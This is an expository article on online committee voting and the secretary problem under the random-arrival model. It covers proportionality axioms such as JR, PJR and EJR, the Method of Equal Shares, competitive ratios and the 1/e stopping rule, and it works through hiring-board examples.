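# The random-arrival model in online voting and selection

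## Voting on candidates who arrive one at a time

Online multi-winner voting fills several seats from candidates who appear one at a time, and voters must accept or reject each one before seeing the next. It combines the older subjects of committee elections, in which voters pick a set of winners from a complete list of candidates, and the secretary problem, a puzzle from the 1950s in which a single employer interviews applicants in sequence and cannot call anyone back. How well the voters can do depends on the order of arrival. An adversary may choose this order, or, in the random-arrival model, every order is equally likely.

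The set-up has n voters, m candidates and k seats, with k smaller than m. Candidates arrive one at a time, and every voter submits a ballot on each candidate as they arrive. An online rule then accepts or rejects the candidate immediately and irrevocably, using only the ballots submitted so far. An offline rule decides using the ballots on all m candidates. *Online Approval Committee Elections* (Do, Hervouin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a research unit that interviews applicants for a team one at a time, with jurors from different backgrounds. A good applicant who is kept waiting will probably find another job. A jury can also treat each skill it is looking for as a voter that approves the applicants who have it.

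### A hiring board with two posts

The running example comes from Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin (2025), in *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem*. Half the hiring board of a mathematics department are theoreticians and half are applied mathematicians. They have two posts to fill and six applicants, c1 to c6, who come in that order. Members of the same field give the same scores:

| Applicant | Score from theoreticians | Score from applied mathematicians |
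|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0 | 2 |
| c2 | 1 | 0 |
| c3 | 2 | 0 |
| c4 | 0 | 3 |
| c5 | 0 | 1 |
| c6 | 0 | 3 |

If each field's scores are counted once, the pair with the highest total is c4 and c6, with 6 points. All 6 points come from the applied mathematicians, so half the board gets nothing. Replacing either candidate with c3 lowers the total to 5 but gives each field a colleague it wants. An offline rule can compare these two options because the whole table is available.

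The board sees only the rows up to the current applicant. When c1 comes in, it sees a 2 and a 0 and cannot tell whether 2 is a high score. If, for each field, it hires the first applicant who gets any points from that field, it takes c1 and c2, for a total of 3. If c4 and c3 had come first, the same rule on the same ballots would have reached 5. Waiting is also risky, because a board that has hired nobody by the time c5 arrives must take both c5 and c6 to fill its posts, which totals 4 points and again leaves the theoreticians with nobody.

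### Approvals and cohesive groups

The table shows cardinal ballots, which give each candidate a non-negative score. A voter's satisfaction with a committee is the sum of her scores for its members. An approval ballot allows only a yes or a no for each candidate, equivalent to a score of 1 or 0. Do and colleagues prefer approvals because a yes or no is easy for a juror to give, but if the board switched to them, the theoreticians could no longer express that c3 is twice as good as c2. The switch would also make the online problem easier, because a voter would value all the candidates she approves equally, whereas with scores a better one may always arrive later.

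The representation that a group of voters can fairly expect is easiest to define when voters cast approval ballots. With n voters and k seats, there are n/k voters per seat. A group is ℓ-cohesive if it has at least ℓ · n/k members and its members all approve at least ℓ of the same candidates. Such a group is large enough for ℓ seats and agrees on enough candidates to fill them.

Under both conditions, some voters have no claim to a seat. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, describes an election with five voters and two seats. Three voters approve the first two candidates, and the other two approve only the third. Electing the first two candidates gives 6 approvals in total, compared with 5 for electing the third and one of the others, but two voters then approve of neither winner. Because a group needs at least two and a half voters to claim a seat,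 those two are not a cohesive group, and the requirements below allow the outcome.

### Three strengths of representation

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) introduced the weakest and the strongest of these requirements in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*. The weakest, justified representation (JR), holds if every 1-cohesive group contains at least one voter who approves some member of the committee. Suppose there are three voters and three seats. The first voter approves only candidate w, while the other two both approve x, y and z. If the seats go to the candidates with the most approvals, x, y and z win. Because there is one seat per voter, the first voter is a 1-cohesive group on her own, and the committee fails JR because she approves none of its members. Replacing any one of the three winners with w gives a committee that satisfies JR.

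JR never guarantees a group more than one representative, however large the group is, so Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, do not regard it as a requirement of proportionality. A second profile from Aziz and colleagues shows this weakness. Out of 100 voters, 98 approve a and b, one approves c and one approves d, and there are three seats. The committee of a, c and d satisfies JR because a represents the 98 voters, even though they are numerous enough for two seats and agree on two candidates.

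That committee violates proportional justified representation (PJR). As defined by Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues (2016) in *Proportional Justified Representation*, PJR requires that, for every ℓ-cohesive group, the committee include at least ℓ candidates who are each approved by at least one member of the group. The 98 voters are 2-cohesive, but only one of their candidates has a seat, so b must be elected too.

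PJR counts for the group as a whole, and different members may approve different winners. Extended justified representation (EJR) is stricter: in every ℓ-cohesive group, at least one voter must herself approve ℓ members of the committee. The difference shows in a profile of Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues with eight voters and four seats:

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
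| Approves | p | q | r | s | p, x, y | q, x, y | r, x, y | s, x, y |

The committee p, q, r, s gives every voter a representative, with each winner representing exactly two voters, but it fails EJR. Voters 5 to 8 are a 2-cohesive group, because there are four of them, at two voters to a seat, and all approve x and y. Together they approve all four winners, so PJR holds, but each of them approves only one winner, so EJR fails. The committee p, q, x, y satisfies EJR but leaves voters 3 and 4 without a representative. Any committee that satisfies EJR here must leave some voter unrepresented, since only p, q, r, s represents everyone.

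The same profile shows why EJR requires only one satisfied voter in each group. Suppose every member of an ℓ-cohesive group had to have ℓ representatives. Voters 1 and 5 share p, and voter 1 approves nobody else, so p would need a seat. By the same argument, q, r and s would need seats, leaving no room for the second representative that voters 5 to 8 would each be owed. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020) point out in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* that requiring a single satisfied voter is stronger than it looks. When the satisfied voter is removed, the remaining voters usually still form a cohesive group, perhaps for one seat fewer, so EJR applies to them too.

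EJR implies PJR, and PJR implies JR. Aziz and colleagues proved that every approval profile has at least one committee that satisfies EJR, so an online rule that falls short of EJR does so because it cannot see later candidates, not because the ballots make EJR impossible. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (Aziz and Huang, 2017) shows how to find such a committee quickly. The algorithm gives a committee 1 point for a voter's first representative, 1/2 for her second, 1/3 for her third and so on. It starts from any committee and keeps swapping a member for a non-member, which an online rule cannot do, as long as the swap raises the total by enough.

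### Representation measured in scores

Under cardinal ballots there is no clear line between candidates whom a group supports and candidates whom it does not. Peters and colleagues therefore measure agreement by the lowest score that any member of the group gives. Let S be a group of voters and T a set of candidates no larger than the group's share of the seats, so that |S|/n ≥ |T|/k. Write $a_S(c)$ for the lowest score that any member of S gives candidate c, and $u_i(W)$ for the sum of voter i's scores for the committee W. In the compact form that Neoh and Teh (2026), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, use, W satisfies EJR if for every such S and T some voter i in the group has

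$$u_i(W) \;\ge\; \sum_{c \in T} a_S(c).$$

The right side is the value the group could secure by using its share of the seats to elect T, counting each candidate at the lowest score any member gives it. The left side is the value that one voter actually gets. If all scores are 0 or 1, the formula reduces to EJR for approval votes.

On the hiring board, the theoreticians are half the voters, so they can claim one of the two posts. If T contains only c3, the right side is 2, and only a committee that includes c3 gives a theoretician that much. For the applied mathematicians, the right side is 3 if T contains only c4 or only c6, so the committee must also include one of those two. Only two committees therefore satisfy EJR, c3 with c4 and c3 with c6. The committee of c1 and c2 fails, although it gives each field a candidate.

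PJR for scores has the same right side. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (Baharav, de Raaij and Totschnig, 2026) defines the left side by taking the highest score that anyone in the group gives each committee member and adding these scores up. The pair c1 and c2 fails this test too, because the theoreticians get 1 point against a claim of 2. JR is far more lenient. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin's version for scores applies to each group that is large enough for a seat and whose members all value the same candidate, and it requires only that someone in the group get more than zero from the committee. The pair c1 and c2 passes, so with cardinal ballots JR can hold even when both fields get much less than they could have had.

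### The Method of Equal Shares

The best-known offline rule for meeting these requirements is the Method of Equal Shares (MES), which Peters and colleagues still called Rule X. Each seat costs 1, and every voter starts with k/n, so together they can pay for exactly k seats. To elect a candidate, each of her supporters pays the same rate per point they gave her, or all their remaining money if that is less. At every step MES elects the candidate with the lowest rate per point, and it stops when no remaining candidate has supporters who can together pay for a seat.

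Suppose that the hiring board has four members, two from each field, so that each starts with 1/2. The two applied mathematicians give c4 three points each, so they can cover its price of 1 at a rate of 1/6 per point, with each paying 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. The rate for c6 is the same, while c1 and c3 would cost 1/4 per point and c2 and c5 would cost 1/2. If the tie goes to c4, the applied mathematicians spend all their money, and c6 cannot be elected despite its high score because its supporters have nothing left. The theoreticians still have their money and buy c3. MES thus elects c3 and c4, one of the two committees that satisfy EJR.

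Supporters who give a candidate different scores pay different amounts. In an example from Skowron, where the candidates are projects with different costs, one project costs 2 and has two supporters, who value it at 2 points and 1 point. They pay 4/3 and 2/3, so both pay 2/3 per point. A third of the budget in that example remains unspent because no other project's supporters have enough money between them to buy it. In a committee election, seats can stay empty for the same reason, and another rule then has to fill them.

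MES protects cohesive groups because each group holds its share of the money from the start and spends it on the candidates that give it the most satisfaction for their price. A group could end up short only if its money stayed unspent, and Peters and colleagues prove that this cannot happen to a cohesive group. For approval ballots, MES satisfies EJR exactly. For scores, it satisfies EJR "up to one" candidate, meaning that in each cohesive group some voter either reaches the value on the right side of the formula or would exceed it if one more candidate from T joined the committee. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin state the guarantee without this qualification, but Baharav and colleagues make clear that the qualification applies to scores even when every candidate costs the same. Committees that satisfy EJR exactly exist for scores, but Baharav and colleagues prove that no rule of the usual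 sequential kind, which adds one candidate at a time without regard to later choices, always produces one, even if no score exceeds 3. Part of the difficulty with cardinal ballots is therefore present even when all candidates are known from the start.

### The offline outcome as yardstick

An online rule cannot run MES or hire the pair with the highest total, because it would need ballots that do not exist yet. Once the online rule has finished, Do and colleagues use all the ballots to compare its committee with what an offline rule could have chosen.

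When the aim is a high score, the competitive ratio of an online rule is the fraction of the best offline value that the rule is guaranteed to achieve in expectation, on every profile it might be given. The ratio is at most 1, though some papers use its inverse. The expectation is over the random order, if there is one, and any random choices the rule makes. On the hiring board the best total is 6, so hiring the first applicant whom each field likes achieves 3/6 in the order of the table and 5/6 if c4 and c3 come first. A single profile can only give an upper bound on a rule's ratio, since the guarantee has to hold for every profile.

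A finished committee either satisfies JR, PJR or EJR or does not, so these tests need no fraction. They cover every candidate who appeared, including those the rule rejected early and those who came after the last seat was filled. The same committee can rate very differently on total approvals and on representation. Do and colleagues describe a profile with as many seats as voters and twice as many candidates, for example ten voters, ten seats and twenty candidates. Each of the first ten candidates is approved by one voter, a different one each time, and all ten voters approve each of the last ten. A rule that accepts the first ten satisfies PJR, but it collects 10 approvals where the best committee has 100. It also fails EJR badly, because all ten voters agree on ten candidates and each voter has only one representative. If the ten unanimous favourites had come first, a rule that accepts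 anyone with enough support would have filled every seat with them.

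## What a uniformly random order assumes

In the random-arrival model, an adversary chooses everything about an election except the order in which the candidates appear. *Random-Order Models* (Gupta and Singla, 2020) defines the model for online problems in general. In voting, the adversary, who knows the online rule, fixes the m candidates and every voter's ballot on each of them. The candidates then arrive in a uniformly random order, meaning that each of the m! possible orders has probability 1/m!.

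Write P for the candidates and ballots that the adversary fixes, π for the order, and r for the outcomes of any coins that the rule tosses. The competitive ratio is

$$\inf_P \; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi, r}\,[\mathrm{ALG}(P, \pi, r)]}{\mathrm{OPT}(P)},$$

where ALG is the value of the committee that the online rule elects. OPT, the best offline value, does not depend on π.

Six applicants can arrive in 6! = 720 orders. Suppose the board again hires, for each field, the first applicant who gets any points from that field. The theoreticians get c2 or c3, whichever comes first, so they receive 1.5 points on average. The first of the four applied candidates is equally likely to be any of them, which gives an average of (2 + 3 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.25 points. The expected total is 3.75, or 0.625 of the best total of 6. An adversary who chose the order could reduce the total to 2 by putting c2 before c3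 and c5 before the other applied candidates. Even in random order, the rule does worse with some other scores. For example, if the adversary raises c4's score from 3 to 1,000, the expected total is only about 0.25 of the best total.

### Assumptions

The model assumes that the arrival order is uniformly random and independent of the ballots. It does not fit if strong applicants tend to apply early, or if jurors grow stricter during the day, which makes an applicant's scores depend on her position. A board that has all the names in advance can make the assumption true by drawing lots for the interview slots. In *Online Learning in the Random Order Model*, Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025) likewise advise shuffling the data for a learning algorithm when its order can be controlled.

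Most rules also need m, the number of candidates, in advance. The standard rule for hiring one person rejects roughly the first m/e applicants, about 37%. A rule that must fill every seat uses m to detect when only as many candidates remain as there are empty seats. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin build this safeguard into their rules. In Gupta and Singla, whether the rule is given the number of arrivals depends on the problem.

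The model assumes nothing about how good the candidates are. One may be worth a thousand times as much as all the others together, and the rule has no forecast of this. The voters need not be independent either. They may all agree, or split into two camps that want opposite things, as the hiring board does. The guarantees do assume that ballots are truthful. Dughmi and Wilder (2017) state this assumption explicitly in *Combinatorial Auctions with Online XOS Bidders*, where bidders arrive in random order.

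### Three facts about a fair shuffle

Proofs about random arrival rely mostly on three facts. One is that each of the m candidates is equally likely to arrive in each position. If a candidate is in position i, the others can fill the remaining positions in (m − 1)! ways, so the probability is (m − 1)!/m! = 1/m.

Another fact concerns the best of the candidates seen so far. Fix a position i and suppose we know which candidates came before it, but not in what order. All (i − 1)! orders of these candidates are still equally likely, so the best of them is equally likely to stand in any of the first i − 1 positions. It therefore falls within the first t positions with probability t/(i − 1), whoever arrives at position i. The chance that a given candidate arrives at position i, and that the best of her predecessors was among the first t, is

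$$\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{t}{i-1}.$$

For the fifth of six applicants and t = 2, this product is 1/6 × 2/4 = 1/12. Gupta and Singla's proof for hiring one person and Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin's proof for an online version of MES both add up this product over all positions after t.

Fixing the set of early arrivals but not their order is useful more widely. Suppose that after each arrival a rule runs an offline method on everyone seen so far, to check whether the newcomer would win one of the k seats. If the method breaks ties without regard to order, the committee it picks depends only on who has arrived. Given that set, the newcomer is equally likely to be any of the i candidates in it, so she is on the committee with probability k/i. With two seats, that is 2/3 for the third candidate and 1/3 for the sixth. Dughmi and Wilder use this argument to show that goods do not run out too early.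 At step i their offline method gives a certain item to one of the first i bidders, and the online algorithm gives it away only if that bidder has just arrived, which has probability at most 1/i. If the algorithm gives away nothing during the first 64% of arrivals, these probabilities add up to less than 0.45 over all later steps, so the item is still free with probability more than one half.

The same symmetry makes a newcomer's rank among the arrivals so far independent of what happened earlier. *Secretary Ranking with Minimal Inversions* (2018) builds a random order step by step, inserting the i-th newcomer with equal probability at any of the i possible places among those already ranked. The newcomer is thus the best so far with probability 1/i, whether or not the previous arrival was. *Coherent random permutations with record statistics* describes this independence as the characteristic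 feature of the uniform distribution. Other shuffles lack it. *The secretary problem with items arriving according to a random permutation* (2023) considers orders that avoid a certain pattern, such as those in which no three candidates appear from worst to best. Whether a newcomer is the best so far then depends on earlier arrivals, and for some patterns the best possible chance of hiring the top candidate falls below 1/e.

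The third fact is that any initial stretch of arrivals is a random sample: every set of t candidates is equally likely to be the first t. A rule can therefore estimate shares and averages from an observation phase. For numbers between 0 and 1, Bernasconi and colleagues quote a bound by Hoeffding, by which the average of the first s differs from the average of all m by λ or more with probability at most

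$$2\,e^{-s\lambda^2}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and a voter has cast ballots on the first 400. With probability 95%, the share she has approved so far is within 10 percentage points of her share over all 1,000. A sharper bound by Serfling, which accounts for the sample being a large part of the whole, reduces this margin to about 5 points. For the estimate to hold for 100 voters at once, the margin only has to grow to about 8 points.

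In a small election, the first arrivals may not be representative. If the hiring board watches the first two applicants, there is a 40% chance that neither is a theorist, and the board then learns nothing about theorists' scores. Even a large sample provides little information about rare candidates, because a single outstanding candidate either appears in the observation phase, when the rule has to reject her, or is still to come.

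The position at which a kind of candidate first appears also indicates how common that kind is. Huang and Jiang (2026) point out in *The Power of Arrival Times in Random-Order Online Facility Location* that if g of the m candidates are alike, the first of them arrives on average at about position m/(g + 1). In their problem, an algorithm decides where to open facilities for customers who appear one at a time. It should open them where many customers will come, and the first customer from such a place tends to arrive early. Their deterministic algorithm uses this to keep its cost below 2.42 times the offline optimum. In an adversarial order, the early customers need not come from busy places, and the same algorithm's cost can exceed the optimum by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of customers.

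### Arrival times instead of positions

In a uniformly random order, the applicants' positions are not independent. The chance that c4 is among the first three of six applicants is 1/2, and so is the chance for c6, but the chance that both are is 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5, not 1/4. If one applicant takes an early position, fewer are left for the others. Many standard probability bounds require independent events, so they do not apply directly.

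An equivalent model avoids this dependence. Each candidate independently draws an arrival time uniformly from the interval [0, 1], and the candidates arrive in the order of their times. By symmetry, every order is equally likely, so this is still random arrival. Now c4 arrives before time 1/2 with probability 1/2 regardless of when c6 arrives, and both arrive before time 1/2 with probability exactly 1/4. The number of early arrivals is no longer fixed. On average, three of the six candidates arrive before time 1/2, but the number can range from zero to six.

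An algorithm can generate arrival times even when the candidates come without them. Gupta and Singla have the algorithm draw m random times, sort them, and assign the i-th smallest to the i-th arrival. An observation phase that lasts until time δ then has a random length, δm candidates on average, and each candidate falls into it independently with probability δ. Any result proved with arrival times therefore also holds for positions, as long as the algorithm knows m and can make random choices.

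### Candidates drawn from a distribution

A stronger assumption is that candidates are drawn independently from the same distribution. Do, Atif and colleagues (2021) use it for citizens' assemblies in *Online Selection of Diverse Committees*. Organisers contact people one at a time, ask each volunteer for features such as age and gender, and accept or reject the volunteer on the spot. They want a committee of K members that matches the population on every feature, while contacting few people. The supply of volunteers is endless, so there is no total number of candidates m, and the committee always fills up if the selection rule runs long enough.

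In one example, the committee should be half women and half senior. Of the volunteers, 1/3 are senior men, 1/4 are junior men, 1/4 are senior women and 1/6 are junior women. If the organisers know these shares, the best fixed policy is to accept each senior man with probability 1/2 and everyone else with certainty. This policy accepts 5/6 of all volunteers, so a committee of 150 needs 180 volunteers on average. If the organisers do not know the shares, they have to learn them as volunteers arrive.

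Independent draws from a single distribution are a special case of random arrival. The probability of a sequence of draws is a product with one factor for each candidate, so rearranging the sequence does not change its probability. Once we know which candidates were drawn, all their orders are therefore equally likely, as *Random-Order Online Facility Location Beyond Uniform Opening Costs* (2026) proves in a short lemma. A rule that achieves some ratio in random order for every fixed set of candidates, duplicates included, also achieves it on average over the sets that the distribution might produce, even if the distribution is unknown.

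A guarantee for independent draws from an unknown distribution may not hold in random order. *Online Metric Matching with Unknown i.i.d. Arrivals* (Harada, 2026) studies how to assign requests to nearby servers as they arrive. When requests arrive in random order, even the best possible algorithm produces a total distance that exceeds the optimum by a factor that grows with log n, where n is the number of requests. When requests are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, Harada's algorithm keeps that factor to the order of (log log log n)², which hardly grows.

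Bernasconi and colleagues construct an algorithm that shows why independent draws and random order differ. The algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options, staying with the first until a loss of exactly the same size occurs twice. If the losses are independent draws from T possible values, a repeat occurs after about √T rounds, as in the birthday problem. In the random-order model, an adversary can fix T losses that are all different, so the algorithm never leaves the first option. The example is artificial, but it shows that a proof for independent draws does not automatically carry over to random arrival. The same paper gives a general method for adapting algorithms from independent draws to random order with little loss in performance.

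Knowing the distribution helps further. In the prophet model, each candidate's score comes from its own distribution, and the rule can use all these distributions from the start, but an adversary chooses the order. The prophet secretary model combines known distributions with a random order. The table gives the guarantees for hiring one candidate, as reported by Gupta and Singla and in Soto and Valdevenito's *Secretary Problems with Interactive Ordinal Queries* (2026).

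| Model | Scores | Order | Guaranteed fraction of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial arrival | adversary's choice | adversary's choice | 1/m |
| Random arrival | adversary's choice | uniformly random | 1/e ≈ 0.37 |
| Prophet | draws from known distributions | adversary's choice | 1/2 |
| Prophet secretary | draws from known distributions | uniformly random | at least 0.688 |

In the two rows with known distributions, the yardstick is the expected value of the best score.

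### Adversaries and coins

The adversary in the first row is oblivious, meaning that she knows the rule but fixes the order before the rule makes any random choices. An adaptive adversary chooses each candidate after seeing the rule's earlier decisions. The distinction matters only for randomized rules, since anyone who knows a deterministic rule can predict all its decisions. The adversary under random arrival is also oblivious. She fixes the ballots before the shuffle, so she cannot add a better candidate once the seats are full.

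A rule never does worse under random arrival than against an oblivious adversary. Its expected value under random arrival is the average over all m! orders, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest term. Bernasconi and colleagues prove the same for learning algorithms, where independent draws are the easiest setting, random order is in between, and adversarial order is the hardest.

When hiring one candidate, a rule can't get the benefits of a random order by tossing coins itself. It can pick a position at random in advance and hire whoever arrives there, which gets the best candidate with probability 1/m. Gupta and Singla explain why no rule does substantially better in an adversarial order. The adversary can set the scores to 1, M, M² and so on for some huge number M, up to a point picked at random, and make everyone after that worthless. Each new candidate is far better than all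 earlier ones until that point, so the rule has to guess where it is. Shuffling the candidates would make the early ones resemble the later ones, but the rule's coins only randomise its decisions.

A random arrival order can replace some of an algorithm's coin flips. *Deterministically Simulating Barely Random Algorithms in the Random-Order Arrival Model* (Borodin, Karavasilis and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that compares the first two arrivals by any fixed ranking. If all candidates differ, the first arrival ranks higher with probability exactly 1/2, so the comparison works as a fair coin. If some candidates are identical, but not all, a refined version gives a coin that lands on its likelier side with probability at most 0.586. The paper leaves open whether there is any online problem for which a randomized algorithm facing an adversarial order can do better than a deterministic algorithm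 facing a random order.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A guarantee can hold always, with a stated probability, or in expectation. Do and colleagues' work on citizens' assemblies includes all three kinds. Their greedy rule accepts every volunteer who does not push a group above its quota by more than a tolerance ε. If each feature has two values, every group's share of the finished committee is within 1/K + ε of its target, whatever order the volunteers arrive in. But the organisers may have to wait a long time to fill the committee. Suppose a thesis committee of four should have two women and one junior member, and the rule has already accepted a senior woman and two senior men. With no tolerance, the last member must be a junior woman. If one volunteer in a thousand is a junior woman, filling the seat takes a thousand more volunteers on average.

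The fixed policy for known shares is quicker but less exact. For 150 seats and two features with two values each, there is at least a 95% probability that every share is within about 12 percentage points of its target. The guarantee of 180 volunteers holds only on average, so an organiser may need more.

A single rule can also be judged in all three ways on the hiring board. Hiring the first applicant with any points from each field satisfies JR in all 720 orders. It satisfies EJR if it hires c3 together with c4 or c6, which happens when c3 comes before c2 and the first applied candidate is c4 or c6. This has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, or 180 of the 720 orders. The hires total 3.75 points on average, but only 2 points in one order out of eight.

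If a rule hires the best candidate with probability 1/4, its expected value is at least 1/4 of the best score, since scores are never negative. Soto and Valdevenito point out that, similarly, a rule for several seats that accepts each member of the best committee with probability α gets at least α of the best total in expectation. The converse is false, because a rule choosing between candidates worth 100 and 99 points could get 99% of the best score without ever hiring the best candidate. The chance of accepting each member also doesn't determine the chance of accepting the whole committee. If each of two candidates gets in with probability 1/2, both may get in together half the time, or exactly one may get in every time. A high expected number of well-chosen members therefore does not establish JR, PJR or EJR, which are properties of whole committees.

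Random arrival does not make it easier to satisfy a requirement with certainty. Suppose a deterministic rule satisfies a requirement with probability 1 under random arrival, whatever candidates and ballots the adversary fixes. If the rule failed on some profile in even one order, that order would occur with probability 1/m!, so the rule would fail on that profile with at least that probability. The rule must therefore satisfy the requirement in every order, and so under adversarial arrival too. If the rule is randomized, the same argument shows that it fails with probability 0 in each order. The argument also applies to a competitive ratio of exactly 1, because a rule that falls short of the best value in one order cannot compensate by exceeding it in another.

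A rule that Do and colleagues published in 2022 satisfies PJR with approval ballots in every order. No online rule satisfies EJR in every order, so none can satisfy it with certainty under random arrival, because any order can occur. This doesn't rule out satisfying EJR with probability very close to 1, since with 20 candidates a single bad order has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

A small example from Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin shows how much a random order can help. Two voters have two seats to fill from three candidates. The first voter gives a 1 point and the others nothing, while the second gives b 1 point and c 2 points. Each voter can claim one seat, so EJR requires a and c. In a second profile, c is worth nothing to either voter, so EJR requires a and b. If b arrives before c, the rule must decide on b before the two profiles can be told apart, and accepting b is correct only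 in the second. An adversary can always send b first, so no rule succeeds with probability above 1/2 on both profiles. Under random arrival, c comes before b in half of all orders, and the rule can then use c's values to decide correctly. If it accepts b with probability 1/2 in the remaining orders, it satisfies EJR with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 on either profile, and no rule can do better on both.

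## Choosing one candidate: the secretary problem

When a board has one seat to fill and wants a high total score, it can add up the voters' scores for each candidate and treat the sum as her value. It then faces the same decision as the employer in the secretary problem, the simplest setting that shows how much a random order helps.

### When the adversary picks the order

An adversary who controls the order can defeat every rule with the rising scores described earlier. She chooses a position j uniformly at random from 1 to m. The scores up to position j are 1, M, M² and so on, where M is a large number such as 1,000, and all later candidates are worthless.

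Take any deterministic rule. While the scores rise, it sees the same numbers whatever j is, so there is a fixed position s at which it will hire if the rise lasts that long. If the rise ends before s, the rule gets nothing of value. If the rise ends exactly at s, the rule gets the best candidate. If it ends one step later, the rule gets 1/M of the best value, two steps later 1/M², and so on. Averaged over all j, the rule's fraction of the best value is at most

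$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1 + \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{M^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{M}{M-1}.$$

With six candidates and M = 1,000, this bound is 0.1668, barely above 1/6. A randomized rule is a random choice among deterministic rules, so its average over j obeys the same bound. For at least one j the rule does no better than its average, and the adversary, who knows the rule, uses that j. Gupta and Singla use this argument, which goes back to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Hiring at a random position achieves 1/m, so the bound is essentially exact.

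### Shuffling the same scores

When applicants arrive in random order, an employer can use the early ones to set a standard for the later ones. Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2008), in *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems*, illustrate this with three applicants. The employer rejects the first, hires the second if she is better than the first, and otherwise hires the third. This rule selects the best applicant in three of the six possible orders: the two in which the second-best comes first, and the one in which the worst comes first and the best comes second. The employer therefore hires the best applicant with probability 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a random pick.

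The same idea works for any number of candidates. Let m be even, and suppose that no two candidates have the same score. The rule rejects the first m/2 candidates and then hires the first one who is better than all of them. It is certain to succeed if the second-best candidate is in the first half and the best is in the second half, because only the best candidate can beat the second-best. The second-best is in the first half with probability 1/2. Of the m − 1 positions left for the best candidate, m/2 are in the second half, so the probability of both is

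$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{m/2}{m-1} \;>\; \frac{1}{4}.$$

Even with a million candidates, the rule hires the best one more than a quarter of the time. The proof doesn't count some orders in which the rule succeeds, such as those where the two best candidates are both in the second half and the best comes first. With six candidates, the proof gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the probability of success, while the true probability is 0.392.

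### The 1/e rule

To find the best length for the observation phase, suppose the rule rejects the first t candidates, where t ≥ 1, and then hires the next one who is better than everyone before her. If the best candidate arrives at position i > t, the rule hires her unless it has already hired someone else. It has not done so exactly when the best of the first i − 1 candidates was among the first t, because then nobody in positions t + 1 to i − 1 was better than everyone before her.

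Up to this point the argument holds for any order. The random order enters when these events receive probabilities. In a fair shuffle, as shown earlier, both happen with probability 1/m × t/(i − 1). The best candidate has only one position, so the probabilities for different i add up:

$$P(t) \;=\; \sum_{i=t+1}^{m} \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{t}{i-1} \;=\; \frac{t}{m}\sum_{i=t+1}^{m}\frac{1}{i-1}.$$

Bradac, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Algorithms for the Secretary Problem* that the rule hires nobody if an adversary places just one very high-scoring candidate at the start, even if everyone else arrives in random order.

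For six candidates, the formula gives the following chances of hiring the best. Hiring the first candidate without observing anyone succeeds with probability 1/6.

| Candidates observed first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiring the best | 0.167 | 0.381 | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.300 | 0.167 |
| Successful orders out of 720 | 120 | 274 | 308 | 282 | 216 | 120 |

It is best to observe two. For large m, Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, replaces the sum by an integral. If x = t/m is the fraction of candidates that the rule observes, then

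$$P \;\approx\; x\int_x^1 \frac{du}{u} \;=\; -x\ln x.$$

The derivative, −ln x − 1, is zero at x = 1/e ≈ 0.368, where the probability is also 1/e. With the best cutoff, the chance of success falls from 0.5 for three candidates to 0.428 for six and 0.399 for ten, and levels off at about 0.368 as the number of candidates grows. The exact cutoff matters little, since observing a quarter or half of the candidates still gives about 0.347.

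The 1/e rule can fail in two ways. With probability 1/e, the best candidate is in the observation phase and no later candidate is good enough to hire, so the last candidate gets the seat if it must be filled. In another 26% of cases, the rule hires someone else before the best candidate arrives. Candidates in the observation phase have practically no chance of the job, which raises a separate question of fairness.

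### Why no other rule does better

If the employer can only rank the applicants seen so far, no rule improves on a fixed cutoff. This includes more complicated rules, such as one that waits longer after a run of weak applicants.

Suppose the candidate at position i is the best so far. She is the best overall with probability i/m, the chance that the best of all m candidates is among the first i. A candidate who is not the best so far cannot be the best overall, so there is no reason to hire her. Let $V_i$ be the highest achievable probability of success after rejecting the first i candidates. It depends only on i, because in a random order the ranking of the first i candidates is independent of when a new best will appear.

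As i grows, i/m rises, while $V_i$ never rises, because an employer who has rejected i candidates can always reject the next one too and continue from there. So once hiring the best candidate so far is at least as good as going on, it remains so at every later position. The optimal rule therefore rejects everyone up to some position and then hires the next candidate who is the best so far.

The statistician Dennis Lindley calculated these chances backwards from the last position, as Freeman (1983), in *The Secretary Problem and Its Extensions*, describes. After the last candidate nothing is left, so $V_m = 0$. Candidate i is the best so far with probability 1/i, so

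$$V_{i-1} \;=\; \frac{1}{i}\max\!\left(\frac{i}{m},\,V_i\right) + \frac{i-1}{i}\,V_i.$$

For six candidates this gives:

| Position i of a candidate who is the best so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if hired, i/6 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Chance of success if rejected, $V_i$ | 0.428 | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0 |

Continuing is still better at position 2, and hiring is better from position 3 onward. Randomizing the decision cannot help, since a randomized rule only averages over deterministic ones.

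The probabilist Eugene Dynkin found a shortcut that looks only at the moments when a new best candidate appears. If one appears at position i, the next appears at position l with probability i/(l(l − 1)), and she is the best of all with probability l/m. Rejecting the current candidate and hiring the next new best therefore succeeds with probability

$$\frac{i}{m}\left(\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{i+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{m-1}\right).$$

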